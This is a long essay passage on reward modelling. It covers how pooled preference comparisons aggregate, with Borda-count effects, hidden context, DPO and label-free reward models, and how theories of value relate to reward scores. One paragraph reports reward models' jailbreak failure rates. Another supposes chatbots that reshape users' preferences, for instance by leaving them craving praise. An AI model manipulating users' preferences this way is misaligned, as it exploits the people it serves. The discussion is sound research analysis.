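Pooling different people's choices creates a further problem. Suppose 60% of annotators mildly favour response A, which has a utility of 1 for them, while B has a utility of 0. The other 40% strongly oppose A, which has a utility of −10 for them, while B is again at 0. If everyone chooses the response they prefer, A wins 60% of the time, and the fitted lead is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of A. The mean utility of A is

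0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4

and the mean utility of B is 0. The reward score favours A although people are on average much better off with B.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a realistic example in which a company trains an assistant to help high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather see something else. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but could leave poorer students not knowing how to afford college.

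The score gets closer to mean utility if annotators choose less consistently, because their choices then reflect how strong their preferences are. Suppose each annotator in the first example follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities. The 60% with a mild preference for A then choose it only 73% of the time, while the 40% who hate it almost never do. A now wins about 44% of all comparisons, and B leads by 0.25 points.

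But a lead of 0.25 is far from the real difference of 3.4, and the same data could come from a population in which everyone prefers B by just 0.25. Halpern and colleagues show that populations with different mean utilities can produce identical choices unless the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with its advantage in utility. For example, an even split could mean that nobody has a preference, or that half the population strongly prefers one response and half strongly prefers the other.

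These comparisons assume that one person's −10 and another person's 1 are on the same scale. Some economists deny that utilities can be compared across people, and they could say there is no mean utility, so the score can't be a wrong estimate of it. They would also have no reason to treat the score as a measure of the total good a response does.

### Adding a third response

With more than two responses, even the order of the scores can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B and A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. If every pair comes up equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, B wins 70% and C wins 20%, so B scores highest even though most annotators prefer A.

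The best-fitting scores put B first, about 0.3 points ahead of A. They predict the following choices:

| Comparison | Actual choices | Predicted choices |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but they give the correct average win rates. For example, A's predicted shares of 42% and 78% average 60%, as do its actual shares. If the developer removes C, A leads B by 0.41 points, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

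Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores always rank responses by their average win rates when data is unlimited, all pairs are sampled equally often and every response can take any score. Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the eighteenth century. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

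The proof starts from the scores that minimize the total penalty. At that minimum, a tiny change in one response's score cannot reduce the penalty. This requires the response's predicted wins to equal its actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins against the same set of opponents, so the response with more actual wins must have the higher score.

Halpern and colleagues' version also covers unequal sampling, where the average gives more weight to opponents that come up more often. In the example, B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses the developer draws for comparison. The developer's language model usually generates those responses, so the order of A and B can depend on how often the model writes C and how many paraphrases of C it writes. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to near-duplicates, but the developer then has to decide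 which responses count as similar.

Ranking B first may be reasonable. Nobody puts B last, whereas 40% of annotators put A last, and many people would accept a compromise like B. The Borda count favours widely acceptable responses, which critics say means bland ones. The method also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who rank A first pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and A would come first.

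Many developers ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the rule to ranking responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so this seemingly routine step can determine which response comes first.

### When the average is enough

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, what mood they are in and which criterion they are using. Hidden context does no harm if it shifts each response's utility by an independent random amount from the same distribution, because the scores will still usually rank responses by mean utility. Carelessness might have this effect. Poverty affects some responses more than others, since it makes information about the Pell Grant much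 more valuable to an annotator but hardly changes the value of advice on writing an essay.

In general, no method can recover even the order of mean utilities from pooled comparisons, however many there are. The Borda count uses only each response's percentile in each annotator's ranking. An annotator who hates a response and one who finds it slightly worse than all the others both rank it last, so they lower its score equally.

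These results describe an ideal reward model that can give every response any score. A real one must score all responses with the same parameters, which causes further errors. Ge and colleagues, whose proof Halpern and colleagues present, considered scores that are a weighted sum of fixed features of a response. They constructed cases in which every annotator prefers one response but the other gets the higher score. This can happen because the weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, and the unanimous pair may differ in ways that matter little to the overall fit. The proof does not show that such cases are common.

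### Proposed remedies

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model output a distribution of possible utilities for each response instead of one number. A wide distribution would be a sign that people disagree or are using different criteria. They tested this on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which workers had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Even without labels showing which pairs were which, the method detected more hidden context in the combined data than in either part. In one version, the responses accounted for 53% of the variation in estimated utility in the combined data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone.

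They also tested the models on "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A model that predicted a distribution of utilities for each answer did worse, at 32%, when answers were ranked by average utility. Ranking them by the bottom 1% of the distribution cut the figure to 13%, and the model judged helpfulness as accurately as before. This is promising for jailbreaks, but ranking by the bottom 1% means siding with whoever objects most. That seems right for instructions on making a weapon but doubtful for political satire, which is likely to offend someone. The comparisons don't settle which ranking to use, so the developer has to choose.

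Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a training method can lose. They describe the usual reward model as representing a "mythical user" whose utilities best explain everyone's choices. In their model, each real user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose users choose the better response 99.3% of the time when the difference in utility is as large as possible. The paper's bound then implies that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the achievable average utility. The guarantee gets worse as users become more consistent, for the same reason that wavering helped in the example with the mild majority. These are worst cases, and ordinary populations may lose much less.

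The method with the best guarantee, Nash learning from human feedback, does not use a reward score. It trains a system to produce responses that win at least half the time, on average, against those of any rival system. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the system can vary its responses instead of ranking them. For very consistent users, ordinary RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as Nash learning's, and it can be far worse when training has to keep the system close to its starting point. Nash learning would still choose A in the example with the mild majority, because A wins 60% of the time and the data contain no other information.

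Other researchers keep the score and change how they fit it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweighting the comparisons can make the scores respect unanimous preferences and consistent majorities. Reweighting would put A first in the example with three responses. Halpern and colleagues also discuss collecting more information, such as how long an annotator takes to choose, or at least two linked comparisons from each person. Under certain assumptions, two per person are enough to identify the types of annotator and how common each one is.

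### Direct preference optimization

The derivation of direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model, starts from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to achieve high scores without moving too far from a reference model, normally the system as it was before this stage of training. A parameter β sets the cost of moving away. Zhao shows that the ideal system gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(*r*/β). Solving for the score gives

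*r* = β × log(new probability / reference probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels. The developer can put the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the system's own probabilities until they fit the choices. The score is now implicit, and the more training has raised a response's probability, the higher its score.

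DPO simplifies training, but the developer still uses the same comparisons and the same formula. Gölz and colleagues find that DPO and RLHF are equivalent in their setting, so DPO loses as much average utility as RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that DPO replaces the explicit reward model, but "not with a theory of whose preferences count".

The equation also shows how training can exaggerate a small difference. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write A or B, and 60% of annotators choose A. If β is 0.1, the ideal system writes A about 58 times as often as B. This happens in both RLHF and DPO, even if the score accurately estimates the annotators' choices.

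### Reward models without human labels

Some recent reward models learn from comparisons that no person made. Li and colleagues took captions from the web and changed a detail in each, for example by turning a red fence blue. They then trained a small scoring layer on top of an existing vision-language model to rate the original caption above the altered one. The largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench, a test of how well models judge responses about images. The researchers did use human-labeled data to choose which layer of the vision-language model to read from.

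In an idealized version of this method, the score is the logarithm of how likely a caption is among the originals divided by how likely it is among the altered ones, plus a constant. So it estimates how much a caption looks like an original rather than an altered copy. Captions with higher scores are usually more accurate, because the alterations introduce errors, but the score doesn't directly measure how wrong a caption is. A reward model trained instead on comparisons between human captions and a model's captions of the same images did worse than chance on one benchmark, apparently because it had learned to recognize differences in style or length. Two scorers trained on different halves of the altered captions did about equally well on the benchmark, but differed by 6.4 points at spotting invented details.

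Comparisons constructed without human labels can also avoid some of the problems of human ones. *IsoVRBench* (2026) compares two video reward models with the same design, one trained on constructed comparisons and the other on human preferences. The model trained on constructed comparisons scored higher on one benchmark, at 60.1 against 56.3, and somewhat lower on three others. On that first benchmark, the model trained on human preferences underrated videos from two generators absent from its training data, so it may have partly learned which generators people liked.

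A language model can also supply the judgments. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that scores each step of a chain of reasoning. The language model it was built on supplied its training signal, without human annotations or checked answers, and it was competitive with models trained on expert annotations. Its scores estimate how that language model would judge each step, which may differ from an expert's judgment.

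None of these methods requires anyone to have a preference, although the two that use comparisons rely on much the same mathematics as ordinary reward models. The mathematics of scoring therefore does not commit a developer to the preference-satisfaction account. The developer's reason for thinking the winners of the comparisons are better commits them to that account or to some other theory of value.

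With human labels, the difference between two responses' scores for the same prompt estimates how strongly annotators tend to choose one over the other. The estimate depends on who the annotators are, what instructions they follow, and which comparisons are used to infer it.

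## Goodness as satisfied preference

A reward score fitted to human comparisons estimates which response annotators tend to choose. If goodness consists in satisfying preferences, whether this score measures goodness fairly directly depends on whose preferences count and what those preferences are about.

### Good for someone and good overall

*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) treats the preference satisfaction account as a theory of welfare, or what is good for a person. On this theory, satisfying someone's preferences makes them better off than they would be in an otherwise identical situation where those preferences were unsatisfied. A preference is satisfied if what the person prefers actually happens, whether or not they feel satisfied.

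This makes preference satisfaction quite different from customer satisfaction. A user could be delighted with the long answer about the rice and still get sick, which they didn't want.

The main rivals to a desire-based view are hedonism, on which welfare is pleasure and the absence of pain, and objective-list theories, on which things like health and friendship are good for people whether or not they want them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives some reasons to prefer the desire-based view. Objective-list theories seem to allow that something could benefit a person even if it left them "utterly cold". Hedonism faces the problem of the experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined device that would give its users any experiences they liked. Many people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not just feel as though they were doing them. A chatbot that made people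 feel well informed without informing them would resemble the machine on a smaller scale.

A theory of overall good includes more than a theory of welfare, since it also needs an account of whether anything besides welfare matters and how to weigh one person's welfare against another's. If welfare is satisfied preference, someone who wants a rival's bakery to fail may be better off if it does, but it doesn't follow that the world is better.

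Preference theories also differ on which preferences count. Actual preferences are the ones people have. Informed preferences are reasonably consistent ones that people can form with accurate information and careful judgment. Ideal preferences are the ones people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Fumagalli defends the informed account and thinks the ideal one is untenable, partly because a fully informed version of someone might be so different from them that its wishes would have little to do with their good.

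The informed-preference view must be refined to apply to a chatbot's answers, because a user who already knew about the toxin would need neither answer about the rice. Defenders of the informed and ideal versions therefore ask what a better-informed person would want for their actual, less informed self. A user who knew about the toxin would want their uninformed self to read the short answer.

### Whose preferences the comparisons contain

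On any of these versions, the preferences that matter are those of the people the responses affect, and they concern outcomes those people live with. An annotator usually compares two pieces of text meant for someone else, and so at best reports on that person's preferences. Whose preferences to satisfy is the most important detail on the preference-satisfaction account, but alignment research is often vague about it. In the audit by Smart and colleagues, 91% of the papers did not refer to any specific group whose values a system should follow.

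*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that annotators' choices are mostly not preferences in the relevant sense. Annotators answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions, so they judge whether it is good as a response of a certain kind. They needn't want it for themselves or think it would make anyone's life go better.

Developers who ask people about their own wishes can still ask about the wrong ones. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers may be a good guide to their immediate welfare. But the same users might think, all things considered, that the model shouldn't generate these stories, because it would be unfair to the writers.

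Users who compare two answers to their own question are the right people to ask, but they are choosing between texts, usually before they find out what happens when they act on either one. Their preference for a text depends on what they believe will result from it, and if that belief is false, getting the text they prefer may prevent the outcome they want.

### Adding up people's good

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that alignment researchers have used to argue that an AI system should maximize a sum of people's utilities. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present it, the theorem starts by assuming that each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Among other things, this means that each person can rank any two options, including gambles, and that the rankings are consistent. The system's preferences must obey the same axioms, and everyone must agree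 about how likely the various outcomes are. The last assumption is that if every person prefers one option to another, the system does too. It follows that the system's utility for an outcome *x* is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

The weights are the same for every outcome, but the theorem does not fix their size. Harsanyi gave a separate argument for making them equal, in which a person chooses for a society without knowing which of its members they will be. If they think they are equally likely to be anyone and are neutral about risk, they will choose whatever gives the highest average utility.

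Equal weights mean little, however, until everyone's utilities are on the same scale. Suppose Ana's utilities are 1 for response A and 0 for response B, while Ben's are 0 for A and 3 for B. With equal weights, B wins by 3 to 1. Dividing Ben's utilities by ten doesn't change his preferences, including those about gambles, but now A wins by 1 to 0.3. Choosing a scale requires a view about how to compare Ana's good with Ben's, and neither person's preferences provide one.

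Pooled comparisons don't supply one either. Developers usually can't even use them to estimate a separate utility function for each person. Harsanyi's utilities also get their scale from choices between gambles, whereas reward scores get theirs from how consistently annotators choose.

The weights that ordinary reward modeling gives to annotators are mostly accidental. An annotator who completes 1,000 comparisons influences the fit far more than one who completes ten, although nobody thinks the first annotator's welfare matters more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes training on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors as optimizing "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". That rule is roughly the Borda count, which ranks responses by how often they win rather than by how much good they do.

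Someone who thinks overall good is total welfare doesn't have to weight annotators equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the rule a developer uses to combine judgments from the standard that makes an outcome right. People who are often the targets of some form of abuse tend to know more about its effects, so giving their judgments of harm extra weight could make the estimate of total welfare more accurate. To do this, the developer would need to know whose judgments are more informative about welfare, which the comparisons alone don't show.

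### Personalized reward models

A developer could avoid some of these problems by fitting a separate reward model to each user. Gölz and colleagues point out that if one person with fixed utilities compared the same pairs many times, and their choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the fitted scores would recover that person's utilities up to an added constant. Each model would then represent the right person's preferences and, at least for that person, how strong they are. Separate models would also stop a majority with mild preferences from outvoting a minority with much stronger ones, as long as each user's answers affect only that user.

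That is an improvement, but few users would put up with comparing the same two answers repeatedly, so a practical system would have to borrow data from similar people. Training for groups is also difficult. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes how a method that guarantees decent average welfare for the whole population may guarantee nothing for a particular group within it. If the groups overlap, the developer can't serve each one separately, because a user who is a nurse, a pensioner and a Spanish speaker can receive only one mix of responses.

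Personal scores also aren't a reliable way to compare how much different people care. If Ana chooses carefully and Ben is often distracted, the gaps between Ana's scores will be larger even if Ben cares just as much. A personalized model is also still a model of preferences between texts. For a user who enjoys compliments and knows nothing about toxins, it might favor the long answer about the rice even more strongly than a pooled model would.

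One person's preferences may not fit on a single scale either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone might prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country should settle the choice, but it may well not. A reward model gives each response a single number, so two responses either tie or one ranks higher, and the model can't represent options that are neither better, worse, nor equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think single scores are acceptable for narrower tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another.

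### Mistaken and selfless preferences

Philosophers and economists have raised several objections to the idea that satisfying people's preferences is good for them. These objections would apply even if a developer had the preferences of the right people.

People often prefer things because they believe something false. The informed version of the account handles these cases easily, since the user would no longer prefer the long answer after learning about the toxin. Working out someone's informed preferences from their choices is harder. Fumagalli draws on a method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which ranks one option above another for a person if they never choose the second when the first is available. If the person's choices vary with things like wording, the method leaves the ranking open unless some of the choices rest on a demonstrable mistake. A choice is a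 mistake if the person had the relevant information but misunderstood the options, and would have chosen differently had they understood them.

Reward-modeling data rarely allow such a test, because each annotator usually sees a given pair only once. The definition of a mistake is also narrow, since an annotator who could not have learned about the toxin would not count as having made one.

Critics such as the economist Robert Sugden see no reason to believe that an "inner rational agent" with well-informed, consistent preferences lies beneath our muddled choices. Fumagalli replies that the theory doesn't need such an agent, only some preferences that meet the conditions, however people formed them. When someone's willingness to pay changes with the wording of the question, an economist can still report the lowest and highest amounts. This reply seems sensible, but it supports reporting a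 range, and a reward model usually outputs one number.

Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, objects that satisfying even informed and rational preferences does not constitute well-being. Fumagalli answers that satisfying such preferences tends to bring people more of what benefits them, and that the disputed cases are difficult for other theories too. This is a good argument for relying on informed preferences, but a weaker one for the claim that welfare consists in satisfying them, because someone who regards preferences only as good evidence of welfare would expect the same tendency.

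Many preferences are also not about the person who has them. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone meets a stranger with a serious disease and strongly wants the stranger to recover. Years later the stranger recovers, but the person has forgotten the meeting and never hears about it. It is hard to believe that the recovery made that person's own life go better. Nearly all annotators' preferences about responses are likewise not about the annotators themselves, since they concern what some unknown user will read.

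Defenders of the account can count only preferences about one's own life, but they have to define these carefully. Hausman notes that if preferring something just meant expecting to benefit more from it, people would by definition prefer what they believe is good for them. If preferences instead exclude moral commitments, then keeping a commitment that conflicts with one's preferences always makes one worse off, which also seems wrong. The philosopher Chris Heathwood, whom *AI Wellbeing* discusses, takes another approach. He holds that well-being depends on what genuinely attracts people, not on mere dispositions to behave in certain ways. An annotator who dutifully picks an accurate answer they find dull is disposed to choose it but not attracted to it.

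Malicious preferences are mainly a problem for theories of overall good. Harsanyi proposed excluding "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". Other philosophers reply that satisfying a spiteful wish might still benefit the spiteful person, even if nobody should help satisfy it. Developers who train a chatbot to refuse to write harassing messages in effect agree with Harsanyi about what to promote. But excluding those preferences requires a moral judgment that the preferences themselves don't contain.

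### Preferences that adapt, and preferences that AI changes

People also adjust their preferences to what they can get. Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* cites the economist Amartya Sen's examples of a destitute beggar, a landless labourer and a subjugated housewife who might all judge that their lives are going well. If they have stopped wanting what they can't have, satisfying their remaining wants may do little for them.

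A defender of informed preferences can ask what these people would want if they properly understood the alternatives. This helps with someone who has never heard that a different life is possible, but it is less convincing for someone who knows all about the alternatives and has lost the desire for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point about changes in values in general. When people learn a fact, their new preferences are better informed in a clear sense, but this may not be true when their values drift or an addictive environment reshapes them.

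AI systems add to the problem because they can influence the preferences that their developers later measure. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly by interacting with these systems. If so, a standard based on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that satisfies them by changing what they want. For example, one chatbot might gradually teach its users to enjoy difficult proofs, while another leaves its users craving praise. After a year, both groups might prefer their own chatbot's answers by the same margin, and a reward model fitted to their choices would show no difference in quality.

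Judging the chatbots by the preferences people had at the start would avoid rewarding manipulation, but it would also count against the proofs, which the users didn't want at first. A developer could instead give some weight to past, present and future preferences, but would have to decide how much to give each. The most promising reply is to ask whether people would still endorse their new preferences if they understood how they came to have them. Users who learned to enjoy proofs probably would, while many of those who crave praise probably wouldn't. But some who crave praise might say that they like being this way, and the account gives no further ground for disagreeing with them.

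### Preferences as evidence of welfare

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) offer a way to use preferences without claiming that welfare consists in satisfying them. When people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them. This should hold whether welfare is pleasure, satisfied desire or something else. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, Hausman (2012) adds that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare.

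Hersch divides the conditions into three assumptions: people have true beliefs about the available alternatives, they are competent at evaluating what promotes their well-being, and their choices aim at it. Hausman relies on platitudes rather than a theory of well-being to tell when these assumptions hold. Two examples are that enjoyment contributes to well-being and that illness diminishes it.

Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, accepts this as a possible defence but finds it incomplete, because someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least that they are the best evidence available. Fumagalli similarly argues that it is hard to check the reliability of preferences without assuming some theory of welfare. Hausman replies that we know plenty about what is good for people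 without having a theory. That is surely right in cases like food poisoning, but it helps less when theories disagree, for instance about whether a painful truth is better for someone than a comforting illusion.

Hersch objects that the argument supports other measures equally well. Platitudes also suggest that people are often competent to say how satisfied they are with their lives, so life-satisfaction surveys are evidence too. When the measures conflict, Hausman's account gives no reason to trust preferences over the others. In a study of colonoscopies by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman, patients' later evaluations barely correlated with how long the procedure lasted (0.03), but correlated much better with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes (0.67). Patients may therefore prefer a longer procedure with more total pain if it ends gently, even though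 the shorter one does better on a measure that adds up pain from moment to moment.

A chatbot's developer could face the same kind of conflict. Users might prefer one system's answers in comparisons, report more satisfaction with another's a month later, and get food poisoning less often with a third. The comparisons still have some value under Hersch's objection, but the developer needs a reason to rely on them when other evidence favors a different system.

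Annotators don't meet the original conditions, because their choices don't aim at their own well-being. The natural change is to require that they aim at the user's well-being and judge it competently. OpenAI's instructions encouraged roughly this aim, although an annotator in a hurry may have had others. Competence varies with the question, since most people can tell whether an explanation is clear, but many can't tell whether reheated rice is safe. An annotator who sees only the prompt also may not know that the user is pregnant or cooking for a toddler.

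Users who judge answers to their own questions know their own aims and circumstances better than other raters do. But they often ask because they don't know the answer, which makes them poor judges of whether a response is true. Their choices are probably the best evidence on matters like tone and length, and on answers they can test quickly, such as a line of code.

### Preferences built from reasons

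Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the approach they criticize "preferentist". They break it down into four theses:

- People's behaviour approximately maximizes the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximize expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system aligned with one person should act to maximize the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
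- An AI system aligned with several people should do the same for their aggregate preferences.

They describe these as a cluster of views rather than one theory, and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly argue that preferences are not basic. A preference only ranks one option above another, whereas people usually have reasons for the ranking. Those reasons often involve what philosophers call thick evaluative concepts, such as honesty, humour or health, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options under several such concepts, weighs the evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides. An annotator might find the short answer about the rice more honest and the long one kinder, give honesty more weight, and choose the short one.

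The reasons behind a choice matter most when a system is used in a new situation. An annotator who chose the short answer because it was honest would want something different from an answer about a cancer diagnosis than one who chose it because it was short. Treating honesty or helpfulness as simple features of the text may not be enough to predict what each would want. Judging whether an answer is helpful requires working out what the user was trying to achieve and whether the answer would bring them closer to it.

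The argument gives a good reason to learn about more than choices, but it is less decisive against preference satisfaction as a theory of welfare. Someone can accept that people build their preferences out of reasons and still hold that what benefits them is getting what they end up preferring. Fumagalli takes this line, pointing out that Bernheim, whose method is based on preferences, also thinks that people often work out what they prefer only when they have to choose. Rejecting the theory requires the further claim that the reasons matter independently of the preferences they lead to, which a buck-passer believes but a committed preference theorist doesn't.

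Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles instead of with preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants and doesn't pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard. It respects the person's deeper values as well as their immediate requests, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm others. It still has to learn each user's preferences, because it can't help someone plan a holiday without knowing what they like.

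They think that reinforcement learning from human feedback already works somewhat like this. Annotators apply standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a model learns those standards from their choices. This account fits the InstructGPT instructions better than the usual talk of satisfying human preferences. The audit found that most alignment papers use preferences as a stand-in for values, but on this account that finding partly reflects how researchers describe their methods.

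Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards. They favour standards that developers could justify to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject, an idea they take from Scanlon's work on morality. For example, a majority of users might enjoy free copies of a novelist's stories, but the novelist could reasonably reject a rule that allowed them. Where developers can't get actual agreement, they could consider what people would agree to. This approach has a large practical advantage, because people who disagree about what makes a life good may still agree on rules for a chatbot. But like a vote by annotators with real authority, the agreement would settle how the system should behave, not which responses are better.

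### Respect and neutrality

Preferences could remain a sensible working standard even if welfare doesn't consist in satisfying them. One reason is respect for people's own judgment. An adult who knows the risks and wants a blunt answer, or a bad novel, is normally entitled to it, and a developer who overrides the request for that person's own good needs to be right about what is good for them. Another reason is neutrality. A system that follows people's preferences can help both a monk and a nightclub owner without its developer deciding which of them has the better life.

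The alternatives make this second reason more pressing. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that AI should actively support human flourishing, and suggests that virtue, achievement, satisfaction and happiness can reinforce one another. They often do, but they can also conflict, as when an ambitious project makes someone miserable. A system that promotes flourishing then has to favour one over another, and its developer's choice may apply to millions of users.

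Hersch allows that relying on preferences may respect autonomy more than the alternatives do, and that preferences may be easier to measure, but points out that neither advantage makes them a better measure of well-being. Respect for people's judgment is a reason to let them run their own lives, even when they run them badly. This reason is strongest when people make informed choices about their own affairs, and it gives little support to following an annotator's preference between two answers to someone else's question.

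## Goodness as what merits preference: fitting attitudes and buck-passing

An annotator who prefers the short answer about the rice has no stake in the matter, because someone else will eat the rice or throw it away. On the preference-satisfaction account, the annotator's preference is therefore nearly irrelevant. Fitting-attitude theorists ask instead whether the short answer merits being preferred. If it does, the annotator and the user are both right to prefer it. It then matters less whose preferences the data contain and more whether the responses merit them.

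### Meriting a preference

Franz Brentano wrote in 1889 that the good is "that which is worthy of love", using "love" for every kind of favourable attitude. In 1947, A. C. Ewing defined "good" as "fitting object of a pro attitude". A pro-attitude is any favourable response, such as desire, admiration or approval, and it is fitting when its object merits it. Suikkanen, in *Buck-Passing Accounts of Value*, traces similar ideas as far back as Kant. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on these theories extends the idea to comparisons, so that if one thing is better than another, that is because it is fitting to prefer it.

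For example, a joke is funny if it merits amusement, and an audience can laugh at one that doesn't. In an earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Jacobson explains that someone who calls a joke funny endorses being amused by it, rather than reporting or predicting that anyone will be. A comedy club could learn to predict accurately what its Friday crowd will laugh at without any view about which jokes are funny. Similarly, a reward score fitted to preference comparisons predicts which responses people will prefer, whether or not those responses merit preference.

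Many people would explain this the other way round, saying that it is fitting to want pleasure because pleasure is good. G. E. Moore thought that goodness was a basic property that nobody could explain in other terms. Fitting-attitude theorists reply that their account is simpler. If being admirable, lovable, shameful or funny explained which attitudes are fitting, each might have to be a separate basic property, whereas a single relation of fittingness could explain them all. Pleasure, knowledge, beauty and friendship also seem to have little in common except that they merit favourable attitudes, which on this account is what makes them good.

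This dispute makes almost no difference to reward modeling. If the short answer merits preference exactly when it is better, a score that measured whether it is better would also measure whether it merits preference, regardless of which fact explains the other.

Something can also merit being valued when nobody is there to value it. Krister Bykvist imagines a world with happy egrets but nobody capable of valuing their happiness, and this world still seems good. Some fitting-attitude theorists say that it would be fitting to value the egrets' happiness if somebody were there to do it. Others say that it is fitting for us to value it from our own world. Reward models score many responses that no annotator reads, and on either view one of these responses could merit preference over another.

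### Lewis's dispositional theory

Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, proposes a definition of value that sounds similar but leaves out merit. He begins with the rough idea that "values are what we are disposed to value". More exactly, something is a value just when it belongs to the appropriate category and we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. To complete the definition, Lewis has to specify what valuing is, which category is appropriate, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the two sides of the definition match necessarily or only contingently.

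Lewis's position reduces facts about value to facts about human psychology. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, reports that Lewis called it "subjectivism with bells and whistles". It doesn't make people infallible about value, because they may form their opinions in far from ideal conditions. It also doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if we had had different dispositions, although Lewis admits that it comes "too close for comfort".

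A developer who runs a labelling project also answers Lewis's five questions, usually without considering them. The attitude is whatever leads an annotator to pick a response, and the category is responses to a given prompt. The conditions might be limited time, a page of instructions and a prompt written by a stranger. "We" are the people the developer recruited. The last question is how being chosen relates to being better, and the two go together only if the developer has been careful or lucky.

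If a developer defines "better" as "what our annotators tend to choose", the score can be wrong about value only through statistical error. That definition is hard to accept, because it would make the long answer better whenever most annotators believed that reheating makes rice safe and chose accordingly.

A reward score therefore resembles a dispositional theory of value with ordinary labelling conditions in place of ideal ones. It estimates what a particular group of people is disposed to choose in the conditions in which they worked. The closest philosophical theory is probably the simple theory of colour in Jacobson's entry, on which yellow is whatever looks yellow to normal observers in standard conditions. That theory is plausible because it is hard to say what mistake everyone could be making if a lemon looks yellow to them all in good daylight, whereas the mistake in the rice example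 is easy to identify.

### From labelling conditions to ideal ones

A developer can improve the conditions, for example, by hiring food scientists for questions about food, telling them who the user is, and giving them an hour for each comparison. The long answer would then presumably lose almost every time. A score fitted to these choices would come closer to measuring value as Lewis defines it, because the scientists know more about what they are choosing between.

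Preferences formed under ideal conditions would measure merit only if one of two things were true. The developer might define those conditions in normative terms, for instance by requiring that an ideal annotator give every consideration the weight it deserves. Whatever such annotators prefer must then merit preference, but only because the definition already includes merit in the word "deserves". The developer also couldn't recruit these annotators without already having some idea of how much weight each consideration deserves. Alternatively, the developer might define the conditions in psychological terms, such as being informed, rested and unhurried, and people in those conditions might turn out to prefer what merits preference. This seems likely for many prompts. If so, it is a fortunate fact about people and doesn't follow from what value is.

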